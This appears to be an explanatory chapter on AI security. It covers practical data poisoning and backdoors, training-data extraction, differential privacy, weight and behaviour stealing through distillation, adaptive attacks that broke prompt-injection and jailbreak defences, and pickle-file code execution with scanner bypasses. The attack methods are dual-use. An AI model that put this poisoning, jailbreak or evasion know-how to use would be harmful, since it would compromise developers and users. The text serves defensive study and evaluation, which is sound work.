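For years, most papers on poisoning assumed that the attacker could modify the training set, without explaining how. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) described two ways. One is to buy expired domain names. LAION-400M, a popular dataset for image models, is a list of web addresses with captions, and each developer downloads the pictures afresh. When a domain's owner stops paying for it, anyone can buy it and put different pictures at the old addresses. Carlini and colleagues calculated that $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of the dataset, or about 40,000 pictures.

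The other method exploits timing. Wikipedia's editors usually revert vandalism within minutes, but the site copied its articles for dataset builders in a predictable order. An attacker could edit an article just before it was copied, and the dataset would keep the false version even after editors corrected the page.

Graf and colleagues studied comment sections, where an attacker can post without owning a website or predicting a schedule. They inserted comments into saved copies of web pages rather than live sites, then ran the pages through the training-data filters for an open language model. They found comments on 3.4% of pages. Text extraction kept 71.9% of the inserted comments, and 5.5% of those survived the filters. Multiplying these figures gives about a 0.13% chance that an attempt on a random page would end up in the training data.

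At that rate, an attacker would need about 190,000 attempts to insert 250 documents. Trying only pages with comment sections would reduce that to about 6,300, if none of the sites blocked him. Either number is feasible with automated posting. But the inserted comments averaged 37.5 words, while the poisoned documents of Souly and colleagues averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 comments would contain much less poisoned text than the 250 documents in that experiment.

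### Keeping poison out and getting it out

Carlini and colleagues recommended that dataset maintainers publish a cryptographic hash, or fingerprint, of each file. Maintainers of six of the ten datasets they examined adopted this. A hash protects against an attacker who buys a lapsed domain and replaces a picture there, because the new picture doesn't match the fingerprint. It doesn't protect against a comment that was already malicious when the maintainer first collected it. For comments, Graf and colleagues suggest giving less weight to pages where anyone can post without logging in. A developer can do this only by keeping records of where the data came from.

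When a few poisoned documents are enough to corrupt a model, a filter has to catch nearly all of them. If an attacker needs 250 and plants 25,000, a filter that catches 98% still leaves 500. The documents also may not look suspicious. Hu and colleagues got their best results from ordinary technical prose, such as a note about a software change that mentioned the malicious command as a routine installation step. Fake chat transcripts, which are much easier to spot, succeeded 3.2% of the time with the file-path trigger in the same 4-billion-weight model.

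Some developers have a language model rewrite web text before they train on it. In Graf and colleagues' tests, rewriting removed the kind of gibberish that Souly and colleagues planted, but about two-thirds of the biased claims survived.

A defender can also search the finished model for a trigger. As in an evasion attack, the search looks for a small addition that changes the output, but it must have the same effect on many unrelated inputs. In an image classifier, the defender can use the gradient to find a suspicious patch of pixels. Text is harder to search because a three-token trigger drawn from a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens has 8 × 10¹⁵ candidates, and the defender may not know which misbehaviour to look for. *SilentCall* found that attackers who use more poisoned than benign examples are easier to catch, because the model then tends to misbehave without the trigger as well. Careful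 attackers may be impossible to catch this way, since cryptographers have proved, under standard assumptions, that whoever trains a model can plant a backdoor that no efficient test will find.

Retraining from scratch without the poisoned documents removes their effect, but the developer has to know which documents to leave out and pay for the whole run again. Further training on clean data is cheaper but much less dependable. The file-path backdoor worked on 92.0% of prompts after the first stage of clean fine-tuning and on 92.7% after the last. *Thought-Transfer* (2026), which poisoned models that write out their reasoning, reports that clean fine-tuning lowered the attack's success rate only from 81% to 80%. In a second model, two rounds of training on preferred answers lowered the rate from 60% to 51%, but also lowered the model's score on a mathematics test from 63.8% to 51.2%.

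Hu and colleagues conclude that it is more practical to check or restrict an agent's actions before a command runs. Their backdoor had to end in a particular kind of command regardless of what triggered it, and an administrator without machine learning expertise can forbid programs to download and run scripts from unknown websites.

### What a model reveals about its training data

Training usually lowers a model's loss more on the examples it learns from than on new ones. Membership inference exploits this difference. An attacker with a copy of a patient's notes measures the model's loss on them and takes an unusually low value as evidence that the notes were in the training data. If the developer trained the model only on notes from patients of an HIV clinic, learning that a patient's notes were included reveals a diagnosis.

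A fixed cut-off works poorly because some records are easy for any model. A better attack is to train a set of similar models, half with the record and half without, and check which half the target model resembles. This takes experience in training models and enough computing power to train dozens of them.

Training-data extraction recovers the records themselves. The attacker makes a language model produce a lot of text and keeps the passages on which the model's loss is suspiciously low. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues asked ChatGPT to repeat a single word forever. After a while it stopped repeating the word and sometimes output its training data instead. About $200 worth of queries yielded more than 10,000 distinct passages. Text that occurs many times in the data is the most likely to be extracted, so removing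 duplicates helps, but a record that occurs only once may still be extracted.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy does provide a guarantee. Let *M* be a training procedure that involves some randomness, and let *D* and *D*′ be datasets that differ by one record. The procedure is differentially private with parameters *b* and *d* if, for all such pairs and for every set *S* of possible results,

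P(*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*) ≤ *e*ᵇ · P(*M*(*D*′) ∈ *S*) + *d*

Most papers write ε and δ for *b* and *d*. When both are small, the procedure would produce much the same models with or without any one person's record, so an attacker can learn little from the finished model about whether the record was there.

Take *b* = 1 and *d* = 0, and suppose an attacker starts with even odds that a record was in the data. By Bayes' rule, his odds after seeing the model are the prior odds multiplied by P(*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*) / P(*M*(*D*′) ∈ *S*). The definition limits that ratio to *e*¹, or about 2.718. His confidence that the record was there can therefore be at most

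2.718 / (1 + 2.718) ≈ 0.731

or about 73%. This holds for any attack, including ones nobody has invented yet, and even if he knows every other record. If he had started at 1%, he could get no higher than about 2.7%.

The second parameter, *d*, allows for a small probability that the limit fails. It should be far below one divided by the number of records, because otherwise a procedure that publishes one randomly chosen record in full could qualify.

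The guarantee applies to each record rather than each person. With *b* = 1, someone whose address appears in ten documents has a limit of *e*¹⁰, about 22,000, which is too high to give much protection. For the same reason, the method offers little protection against poisoning. It limits the effect of one poisoned document, but the limit for 250 of them is *e*²⁵⁰.

Developers usually achieve differential privacy by changing the training step. The program computes a separate gradient *g*ᵢ for each of the *B* examples in a batch. If a gradient is longer than a chosen length *C*, the program shortens it to *C*. It then adds up the results, adds random noise in proportion to *C*, and takes the step:

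*w* ← *w* − (η/*B*) · [ Σ *g*ᵢ · min(1, *C*/‖*g*ᵢ‖) + noise ]

Clipping limits how far any one example can move the weights, and the noise hides a movement of that size. Each training step still leaks a little information, so the developer has to add up the leakage over the whole run to find *b* and *d*.

The noise and the clipping both make the model less accurate. Clipping weakens unusual examples most because they tend to have the longest gradients. Larger batches dilute the noise but require more computing. In *Unlocking High-Accuracy Differentially Private Image Classification through Scale*, De, Berrada and colleagues (2022) reached 81.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with *b* = 8 and no outside data, while the best ordinary models exceed 99%. With *b* = 8, the limit on the attacker's confidence is 99.97%, so the formal guarantee offers almost no protection, though such a model may well resist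 known attacks.

In 2025 Google released VaultGemma, a language model with a billion weights, trained from scratch with *b* = 2, which means a limit of 88%. Google reported that the model performed about as well as ordinary models from roughly five years earlier. A hospital might accept that loss of performance, but a company selling a general-purpose chatbot almost certainly wouldn't.

### Recovering the weights

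An attacker who can see the scores can extract the weights of the two-word spam filter with two queries. He sends one message containing only "free", which scores 0.8, and another containing only "invoice", which scores -0.5.

*Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov, 2020) argued that model extraction is a problem in cryptanalysis, the study of breaking ciphers, because an attacker can query a network with secret weights just as they can query a cipher with a secret key. The paper's attack works on networks whose units output zero when their weighted sum is negative and the sum itself when it is positive. The output of such a network is a surface made of flat pieces, with a crease wherever a unit switches on. The attacker finds the creases and measures how the slope changes across them, then uses those measurements to work out the weights one layer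 at a time. The attack recovered a network with 100,000 weights almost exactly, using about 3 million queries. It needed very precise numerical outputs, and no comparable attack exists for a model that has billions of weights and returns text.

Researchers have recovered part of a commercial language model from its outputs. In the model's last step, a matrix turns an internal list of *h* numbers into a score for every token in the vocabulary. There may be 100,000 scores, but they can vary in only *h* independent ways. An attacker who collects more than *h* lists of scores can count the independent directions to find *h*, and those directions also determine the matrix, apart from an unknown choice of coordinates. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, did this to two older OpenAI models for less than $20 and found that *h* was 1,024 in one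 and 2,048 in the other.

The mathematics is first-year linear algebra. Getting complete scores from an interface that showed only a few at a time was harder, and OpenAI and Google later changed their interfaces to hinder the attack. The attack did not reveal the other layers, which hold most of the weights. For an attacker who wants all the weights, breaking in and copying the file would be more practical.

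### Copying what a model does

A competitor can copy a model without having its weights by training another model on its answers. This is called distillation, and companies routinely use it to make smaller versions of their own models. In 2026, American developers accused Chinese developers of secretly distilling their models.

*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (Anthropic, 2026), published in February, attributes more than 16 million exchanges with Claude models to three Chinese companies: over 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. The companies allegedly used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, many of them through resellers, because Anthropic doesn't sell access in China. In June, *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reported that Anthropic had made a similar accusation against operators linked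 to Alibaba.

By September the numbers were much larger. According to Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026), a new Anthropic report named at least seven laboratories and attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba, from over 3,500 accounts, or about 43,000 exchanges per account. Each request contained a fixed instruction that made Claude write out its reasoning before the answer, and Alibaba allegedly used the results to fine-tune its Qwen models. Written reasoning is better training material than an answer alone because it also shows the steps.

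Most of the evidence for who did this is conventional. Anthropic cites network addresses, shared payment methods and request metadata that matched the public profiles of senior staff at Moonshot. Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026) reports that the fixed instruction in the prompts also let Anthropic tie all the Alibaba accounts to one campaign.

Two days before the September report, the NSA, CISA and FBI named six Chinese companies in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). The advisory calls distillation the core of these companies' development rather than a supplement to it. At least one detail can't be right as written, because the advisory lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025. Anthropic didn't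 release that model until late September 2025.

China has rejected the accusations. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), published in the state-run Global Times, quotes Tian Feng, a former head of research at the industry institute of the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who called the accusations an attempt to "kick away the ladder". Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* points out that the American companies are themselves accused of training on other people's work without permission, but that doesn't affect whether the campaigns happened. The detail about accounts and payments makes it likely that large-scale copying took place, though outsiders can't check the attribution. The number of exchanges doesn't show how much the copying contributed to the Chinese models.

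The agencies recommend watching for new accounts that immediately run at full capacity, sharing information between companies, and subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers to make them less useful as training data. Honest customers flagged by mistake will also receive altered answers. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) reports that foreign developers have been buying logs of conversations that other people held through legitimate accounts, and better classifiers won't detect this.

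## How can anyone tell whether a defence works?

Developers often test defences such as distillation detectors, poisoning filters and hardened classifiers on published attacks. Real attackers can study a defence first and design a new attack to beat it, which is called an adaptive attack. In three studies between 2018 and 2025, researchers used adaptive attacks to break 32 published defences, wholly or in part.

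### What 1,000 passed tests show

Suppose a company tests its chatbot on 1,000 requests, drawn independently from those its customers normally make, and finds no failures. If the true failure rate is *p*, the probability of that result is (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰. This equals 5% when

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/1000) ≈ 0.003

The company can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 0.3%. A rate of 0.3% would still mean 3,000 failures in a million similar requests.

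An attacker doesn't send requests like the ones tested. Suppose the chatbot fails whenever a request contains a certain odd phrase, which appears in one in a million ordinary requests. The 1,000 tests would almost certainly miss it, and the company's bound would still be correct. But an attacker who finds the phrase can put it in every request and make the chatbot fail every time. More random tests would tighten the bound for customers but wouldn't measure how the chatbot handles inputs that someone has searched for.

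### Defences that hid the gradient

Many early defences for image classifiers appeared to work because they disabled the attack used to test them. For example, a developer might round every pixel to one of a few brightness levels before passing the image to the classifier. A tiny change to a pixel usually leaves the rounded value the same, so the gradient is zero and an attack that relies on it makes no progress. The classifier can still make the same mistakes, and an attacker can find them in other ways.

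Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference. The developers of all nine had claimed, without proof, that their defences could withstand an attacker with full access to the model. Seven defences relied on missing, random or unusable gradients. Athalye and colleagues broke six of these completely, leaving the classifiers with at most 9% accuracy under attack, and broke the seventh partially. The other two were forms of adversarial training. The version by Mądry and colleagues kept 47% accuracy under attack, close to what they had reported.

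The paper also lists five signs that a test has gone wrong. One is that an attacker who has the model's weights does worse than one who doesn't. Another is that an attack fails even with no limit on how much it may change a picture. Such an attack is faulty, because it could succeed by replacing the whole picture.

A defence can pass all five checks for hidden gradients and still be weak, because the checks don't cover every case. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) point this out in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*. Other researchers had begun to treat passing the checks as proof that a defence was sound.

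### Adaptive tests that weren't adaptive enough

By 2020, nearly all new defences came with a test that their developers described as adaptive, up from about a third in 2018. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues chose 13 defences from leading conferences and broke them all. Most added no robustness. The developers of 12 acknowledged that the attacks worked, and the thirteenth team didn't reply.

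Tramèr and colleagues broke the defences with existing techniques. Many developers had tested their defence with an attack that broke an earlier one, without considering what it would take to break their own. In other tests, the attack maximised a quantity that didn't correspond to a wrong answer, so it would have failed even if it had found the maximum.

For each defence, Tramèr and colleagues read the paper and the code, guessed which part might fail, built an attack on that part and revised it when it didn't work. No single strategy would have broken all 13 defences, and they concluded that adaptive attacks can't be automated. Evaluation is therefore a specialist skill. Someone who can run a standard attack program may still be unable to tell whether it failed because the model is strong or because the program was unsuitable.

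### The same mistake with language models

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025) tested 12 defences for language models. Some were meant to stop prompt injection and others to stop jailbreaks, in which users try to get around a model's restrictions. The defences included carefully worded instructions, extra training, separate detectors and hidden checks. The originally reported attack success rates were near zero for most of the defences, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. The success rate against Meta SecAlign, a model trained to ignore injected instructions, rose from 2% to 96%.

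Nasr and colleagues also held a contest with more than 500 human testers. On a selected set of scenarios, the humans collectively succeeded every time, while an automated search succeeded 69% of the time. This is the opposite of the result for image classifiers, where simple programs found mistakes far more reliably than people could, although a crowd has an advantage over one program.

Tramèr and colleagues' claim about automation now looks dated, because automated attacks have since improved. In *Claudini* (2026), AI coding agents started with more than 30 known attack methods and invented new ones. With access to the model's weights, the new methods succeeded 100% of the time against the largest version of Meta SecAlign, compared with 82% for the best earlier automated method. *Claudini* argues that every defence should be tested against at least this kind of automated search.

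### Defences that have held up in 2026

A few defences have survived adaptive tests, most with important qualifications. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defences against an attacker that could see only whether each attempt had succeeded. In tests with one model, GPT-4o-mini, five defences stopped nearly all of the fixed attacks. The adaptive attacker got past four of them but not the fifth, Progent, which checks each action an agent attempts against rules about which tools and inputs it may use.

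Narisetty and colleagues also tested Progent, using a small open model. It reduced the success rate of standard attacks from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an attack designed to fool it did no better, at 2.6%. They acknowledge that disguising the malicious request may have made the agent less likely to follow it. They also work for a company building similar products. Under standard attacks, the agent completed only 27.1% of its tasks with Progent, compared with 45.2% without it.

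*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an attacker that tried to extract secrets from a model over hundreds of rounds. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The only defence that held was a check in ordinary application code, which examined each response before the user saw it and let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. This approach suits secrets that the application already has, but a similar check for harmful advice would be much harder to write.

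Progent's rules and the output check both operate outside the model, which fits David C's advice to limit the actions of a model that can be confused. However, the 15,000 failed attacks don't show that fewer than 0.02% of future attacks would succeed. A random sample of that size would justify such a bound, but these attacks came from one attacker, and a better one might succeed on the first attempt.

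Developers of other defences report good results from their own adaptive tests. *WARD* (2026) reports that its detector for web agents caught nearly all attacks aimed at it, and *APEX* (2026) that no attacks succeeded on two benchmarks. *APEX* left out a third test because the adaptive attacks there were hardly stronger than the originals. *RAISED* (2026) had a similar problem, because its attack program almost never succeeded and so had nothing to learn from. The paper rightly warns that "a failed optimization run is not evidence of adaptive robustness".

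### What a sound evaluation includes

An evaluation should start with a threat model. For an agent that reads email, this might be an attacker who can send any message, knows which defence is in use and wants the agent to forward a confidential file. Testers then know what they may do and what counts as success. The user's tasks also need to be realistic. Ma and colleagues found that attacks succeeded much more often when the user told the agent to do whatever a document said than when the user named the action.

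A test report should also state the attacker's access and budget. In Ma and colleagues' tests with GPT-4o-mini, PIGuard, a detector of injected instructions, let through none of the fixed attacks but 28% of the adaptive ones. In Nasr and colleagues' tests, where the attacker could also see the detector's confidence score, the figure was 71%. The two studies differed in other ways, but a buyer who saw only the result for fixed attacks would greatly overestimate PIGuard.

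An attack's chance of success also depends on how many attempts the attacker gets. Narisetty and colleagues quote Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.5 as a coding agent. Attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, at least one of a hundred would succeed 99% of the time, so some scenarios must be much harder than others. An attacker who can send a hundred emails for almost nothing will care most about the hundred-attempt figure.

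A strong defence can also look perfect if the attacker isn't good enough. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) tested models in 100 scenarios, using 16 cooperating AI agents as the attacker. When weaker Gemini models ran these agents, they almost never succeeded against Gemini 4 Argon, Google's newest model, within 150 queries. When Argon itself ran them, they succeeded in 13 scenarios within 150 queries and in 34 within the full 320. Three leading open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, each resisted in only one scenario.

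Google DeepMind got these results with the extra defences that surround Gemini in its products switched off. The attacker was also trying to trigger a harmless action unrelated to the user's request, such as recording someone's blood pressure when the user had asked to book a tutor. A model might refuse a plainly harmful action more often. But at the time, recent Gemini models had a failure rate below 1% on attacks collected from a public contest between human testers, so the tests still show that a very low failure rate on old attacks can be misleading.

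Human testers should still take part, because they think of things that programs miss. Nasr and colleagues recommend telling them how the defence works.

A defence also has to let the system do its job, since a model that refuses every request is safe but useless. In *The Devil is in the Context* (2026), attacks on newly generated test cases succeeded 17.5% of the time without a defence. CaMeL, which tracks where data came from and restricts where it may go, reduced this to 2.5%, but the agent then completed only 27.5% of its tasks. PromptArmor allowed 7.5% of attacks and kept task completion at 90%. All the percentages are multiples of 2.5, which suggests there were only 40 cases. If so, CaMeL let through one attack and PromptArmor three, too few to tell which is safer, but the difference in task completion is large.

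Finally, other people should be able to repeat the test. Many researchers withhold their attack programs to prevent misuse, so nobody else can run them on the next model. Kurakin and colleagues found only one reproducible open-source adaptive attacker, which broke 2 of 80 scenarios. At a minimum, a report should give the exact model version, the number of attempts and the criterion for success.

### Penetration tests and cryptographic proofs

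A penetration test is an authorised attack on an organisation's systems. The testers agree on a scope and a time limit, try to break in, and report what they find. They use automated tools, but usually rely on their own ingenuity to find new attacks. Nasr and colleagues argue that testing a language model is more like penetration testing than like research on image classifiers. In either case, testers who report no successful attack have shown only that they didn't find one in the time they had.

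The findings are harder to act on when the target is a model. A penetration tester who finds a missing password check can tell the client what to repair, then test the repair. But a tester who makes a model misbehave has found only one of an unknown number of inputs that can do so. Training the model on that input may not help with the others, as the failure of Meta SecAlign suggests.

Cryptographers have a stricter standard. Their proofs cover every possible attacker within stated limits on computation, including one who knows everything about the system except the key. A 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values. Nasr and colleagues say a defence doesn't have this kind of security if someone can beat it by running a cluster of graphics processors for a day.

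Some language model defences also fail more often when the attacker knows how they work. MELON detects injected instructions by running the agent a second time with a different, hidden request. Attacks succeeded 76% of the time when the attacker didn't know about the second run, and 95% of the time when the attacker did.

The guarantees of randomised smoothing and differential privacy come closer to the cryptographic standard, but each depends on a precise definition of what it protects, and nobody has defined "the chatbot gives no harmful advice" that precisely.

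### Why evaluation has become harder

Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that research on attacking and defending language models may go another decade without meaningful progress. Researchers studying image models agreed on the problem but still haven't solved it. With language models, an attacker can write anything, and people disagree about which answers are harmful.

Researchers often use another language model to judge the answers. Some of these judges count any answer that isn't a refusal as a successful attack, even if it is useless to the attacker. Attackers can also fool the judge. If a defence filters answers using a model similar to the judge, it may get a nearly perfect score because both models make the same mistakes. Kurakin and colleagues avoided using a judge by counting an attack as successful only if the agent called one particular tool with the right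 inputs. This made the result easy to check, but it tested something narrower than harm.

To measure a backdoor's effect properly, researchers need to train the same model with and without the poisoned data, but one training run of a large model can cost millions of dollars. Companies also update their models without notice, so two teams that think they tested the same system may have tested different versions.

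Rando and colleagues consider the objection that the field has moved on from toy problems to real ones. They accept that newer models may be harder to attack on average, but see little improvement in the worst case. They recommend that researchers who want to understand the science work on small, precisely defined problems, while those studying practical security can still usefully demonstrate clearly harmful attacks.

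### Raising the attacker's cost

A defence that someone can break may still be worth having. Nasr and colleagues broke every detector they tested, but they accept that detectors stop some unsophisticated attacks.

The best evidence that a defence can make attacks much harder comes from Anthropic. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes classifiers that screen conversations for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic paid testers to look for a universal jailbreak, which here meant a single method that got detailed answers to all eight test questions. The testers found four against an older version, after an average of 27 hours each, one against a newer design, after 100 hours, and none against the final system in more than 1,700 hours. The final system flagged 0.05% of ordinary traffic, compared with a refusal rate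 of 0.38% for an earlier system.

The figure of 100 hours comes from a single success, so it is a rough guide at best. The rate at which testers found serious weaknesses is also uncertain, because they found only 13 in 695,000 queries to the older version and 2 in 226,000 to the newer design. At the old rate, 226,000 queries would have produced about four, and chance alone would give two or fewer about one time in five. Cunningham and colleagues also report that experts outside the paid programme, using automated tools and considerable effort, found universal jailbreaks for an intermediate version that had survived the programme.

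Making attacks take more work protects a model better against some attackers than others. Someone who has to spend weeks sending suspicious queries to a hosted model may give up or lose the account before succeeding. But once someone finds a universal jailbreak, anyone who receives a copy can use it without repeating the work.

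## What does secure model development involve?

Suppose the email provider replaces its two-word spam filter with a neural network. It downloads a small language model whose weights another company published, then fine-tunes it on messages users have labelled as spam or legitimate. Someone could tamper with the filter or steal it at any point from when the provider starts collecting those messages until the last copy of the model is deleted.

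Much of the work of protecting a model is ordinary software engineering. *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* (Booth, Souppaya and colleagues, 2024) adds recommendations for AI to NIST's Secure Software Development Framework, a general list of practices for software developers. The European Telecommunications Standards Institute's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) also covers maintenance and disposal. Both documents concentrate on what developers should do and give little detail on how to do it.

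### Collecting the data

The spammer can again use his own accounts to plant mislabelled "zephyr" messages. The provider can limit how many labels it accepts from one account and look for groups of new accounts that label similar messages. Booth and colleagues recommend checking the origin and integrity of all data before use, and recording which data has no known origin. A data engineer can build these checks, but someone who has investigated spammers will know better what to look for.

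The provider should record when each message arrived and which account labelled it, then compute a hash of the finished dataset. For data from public sources, ETSI says developers should record at least the source, such as a web address, and the date and time of collection, because they will probably discover poisoned data only after training, if at all. A developer who learns that a website was serving poisoned pages in March can use these records to check whether they collected data from it that month.

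Booth and colleagues also suggest keeping the data itself where feasible, because investigators may need it to find the cause of a fault. This is risky for an email provider because the archive contains people's private messages, which a thief may want more than the model.

### Controlling the training code

Someone who can edit the training program doesn't need to send any spam. They could add one line that relabels every message containing "zephyr" as legitimate when the program reads it, so the stored dataset would still match its hash.

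The usual defence is to require a second person to review every change. This works well for training code, as it does for other software, provided the reviewer understands training. Most programmers would question a line that mentions "zephyr", but a change that makes the program sample one group of messages 50 times as often could look like routine tuning. The provider should also fix the versions of its libraries, restrict who can start a training run, and keep the code version, settings and logs from each run. Isolating the training environment also helps.

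Build integrity, the ability to show that a finished program came from the reviewed source code, applies only partly to model development. In conventional software, a second team can sometimes rebuild the program from the same source and check that the two files are identical. If they are, nobody added anything during the first build.

Two training runs usually produce different weights, even with the same code and data. One reason is that graphics processors round their results and may add numbers in a different order each time. For example, a computer that keeps three significant digits rounds 1000 + 4 to 1000, and adding another 4 still gives 1000. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1000 + 8, which rounds to 1010. Training repeats such sums billions of times, and each step starts from the results of the last, so tiny differences grow.

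Developers can often make a training run repeatable on identical hardware, though this usually slows it down. But few can afford to repeat a large run just to check it. Booth and colleagues acknowledge that developers can track source code fully, but can track the training that produces the final weights only to a limited extent. They recommend documenting whatever the secure practices don't cover.

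### Storing checkpoints

During training, the program regularly saves a checkpoint, a copy of the weights that lets it resume after a crash. For a model with 7 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, that copy takes up 14 gigabytes. A long run can leave dozens of checkpoints, and a thief who steals a forgotten one from late in the run gets nearly all the value of the finished model. An attacker who can replace a checkpoint can plant a backdoor without changing the training data or the code.

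Booth and colleagues recommend keeping weights separate from training data and allowing only indirect access to them, for example through a service that runs the model without releasing the weights. They suggest considering a ban on all human access. They also recommend storing reward models separately. A reward model scores another model's answers during training, so an attacker who alters it can change what the other model learns.

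The provider should record a hash when it saves each checkpoint and log everyone who opens it. For further protection, it can encrypt and sign checkpoints and require two people to approve any export. Security engineers already know how to do all of this, and they hardly need to know what the weights do.

### Why loading a model can be dangerous

The provider's first risk comes before training, when an employee opens the downloaded model. Many model files use pickle, Python's built-in format for saving objects. A pickle file is a program for rebuilding the saved objects. Some of its instructions call functions, with both the function and its arguments specified in the file, because Python can't rebuild every kind of object from plain data.

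By default, pickle lets a file call almost any function. An attacker can therefore make the file pass a command to the operating system that sends him the employee's passwords. The command runs with the employee's permissions as soon as the employee loads the file. The model may still work perfectly, so nothing seems wrong.

Other formats store only tensors, which are arrays of numbers. The best known is safetensors, which Hugging Face, the company behind the largest public collection of models, developed. A safetensors file has three parts:

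- eight bytes that give the length of the header
- a header that lists each tensor's name, number type, shape and position in the file
- the numbers themselves.

A tensor of 1,000 by 1,000 two-byte numbers must occupy exactly 2,000,000 bytes, and the loader can check that it does. The format has no instruction for calling a function. A loader could still have a bug, such as accepting a false length, but a programmer can find and fix it like any other coding mistake.

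Safetensors leaves two risks. First, the file doesn't contain the code that combines the tensors into a working network. The user's own software library supplies that code for common designs, but for unusual ones the repository may include Python files, and running them means trusting a stranger's program again. Second, the numbers in the tensors can contain a backdoor, so the model's answers may be untrustworthy even when the file is safe to load.

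PyTorch, a widely used library for training models, has long saved its files with pickle, a format that can run programs when a file is loaded. In January 2025, its developers changed the default so that loading a file permits only a short list of functions. That April, they disclosed that attackers could get around the same restriction in earlier versions and run code, so restricting pickle is evidently harder than using a format that can't run programs.

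### What scanners miss

Public repositories scan uploaded files for malicious code. A typical scanner reads a file's pickle instructions without running them and checks the functions they reference against a list of dangerous ones.

In February 2025, the security company ReversingLabs reported two models on Hugging Face that had escaped this kind of check. Each file contained malicious instructions near the start and was deliberately broken after them. Picklescan, the scanner Hugging Face used, hit an error in the broken part and didn't flag the file. Python carries out the instructions as it reads them, so the attacker's code would have run before Python reached the break. The files were also compressed in a format that PyTorch doesn't normally use and that the scanner couldn't open.

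These two files revealed a weakness, but they don't show how common such attacks are, and they looked more like an experiment than a campaign. Later that year, another security company, JFrog, reported three more ways to get past Picklescan. One was to give an ordinary pickle file an extension normally used for PyTorch models. The scanner's developers fixed these flaws, but a list of forbidden functions can only block those that someone has already identified as dangerous.

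Booth and colleagues include scanning acquired models in a high-priority task, but mention safer file formats only as something to consider in a low-priority one. For a developer who can choose the format, the opposite order makes more sense, because a tensor-only file removes a risk that scanning can only reduce. Scanning is still useful for old models that exist only as pickle files. The safest way to handle one is to open and convert it on an isolated machine that holds no passwords or private data.

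They also recommend scanning all models for backdoors, which is much harder than finding malicious code. The research on triggers suggests that a clean result would mean little if the attacker had been careful.

### A bill of materials

A software bill of materials lists a program's components and their versions. When someone finds a flaw in a library, a company can search its lists for products that use that library. Booth and colleagues recommend similarly tracking a model's origin, the libraries and pipelines used to build it, and any models derived from it. In a draft, Megas and colleagues recommend a bill of materials for AI to make its components more transparent. CycloneDX and SPDX, the two main formats for such lists, both have fields for models and datasets.

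For the spam filter, the list would name the downloaded model and its hash, each batch of labelled messages, the training code and the libraries. If the other company announced that its model contained a backdoor, the provider would know within minutes that the filter was affected. The provider could also use the list to find models trained on private messages, and limit access to those models to people who are allowed to see the messages. Booth and colleagues recommend considering this restriction because a model can reveal its training data.

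The list can't show what the model learned. If it correctly names the batch of messages that contained "zephyr" and gives the right hash, it proves that the provider trained on exactly that batch, including the poisoned messages. Two runs with identical lists can also produce models that make different mistakes. Some entries may be vague, because many companies that publish weights don't publish the training data. The provider may learn only that the downloaded model was trained on "web text".

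A bill of materials is therefore most useful after someone has found a problem by other means. Security staff can maintain one with little knowledge of machine learning, but determining whether a poisoned batch changed the filter requires experiments on the model.

### Testing a retrained model

Spammers change their methods, so the provider has to retrain the filter regularly. Booth and colleagues recommend testing a model again whenever developers retrain it or add a data source. ETSI recommends treating a major update as a new version and repeating the security tests. Neither says how to decide whether the new version is worse.

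Developers of conventional software use regression tests, which check that a program still gives the right output after a change. If a tax calculator used to give the right answer and now gives a wrong one, the change broke something. Applying the same rule to a spam filter would block almost every new version. Retraining alters most of the weights, and the new filter will misclassify some messages that the old one got right, even if it is better overall.

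Suppose the provider tests both filters on the same 1,000 messages. The old one makes 20 mistakes and the new one makes 30. Twelve messages fool both filters, 8 fool only the old one and 18 fool only the new one. Messages that fool both don't help to tell the filters apart, which leaves 26. If the filters were equally good, each of those 26 would be as likely to fool one as the other, like a coin toss. The chance that the new filter would lose at least 18 of them is

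P(*X* ≥ 18) = [C(26, 18) + C(26, 19) + … + C(26, 26)] / 2²⁶ ≈ 0.038

where C(26, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* messages from 26. A difference this large would be fairly unlikely by chance, so the provider should suspect that the new filter is worse. But if no message had fooled both filters, there would be 50 to compare, and the chance of the new one losing at least 30 would be about 10%. The totals of 20 and 30 mistakes are the same in both cases, so a report that gives only totals leaves out something important.

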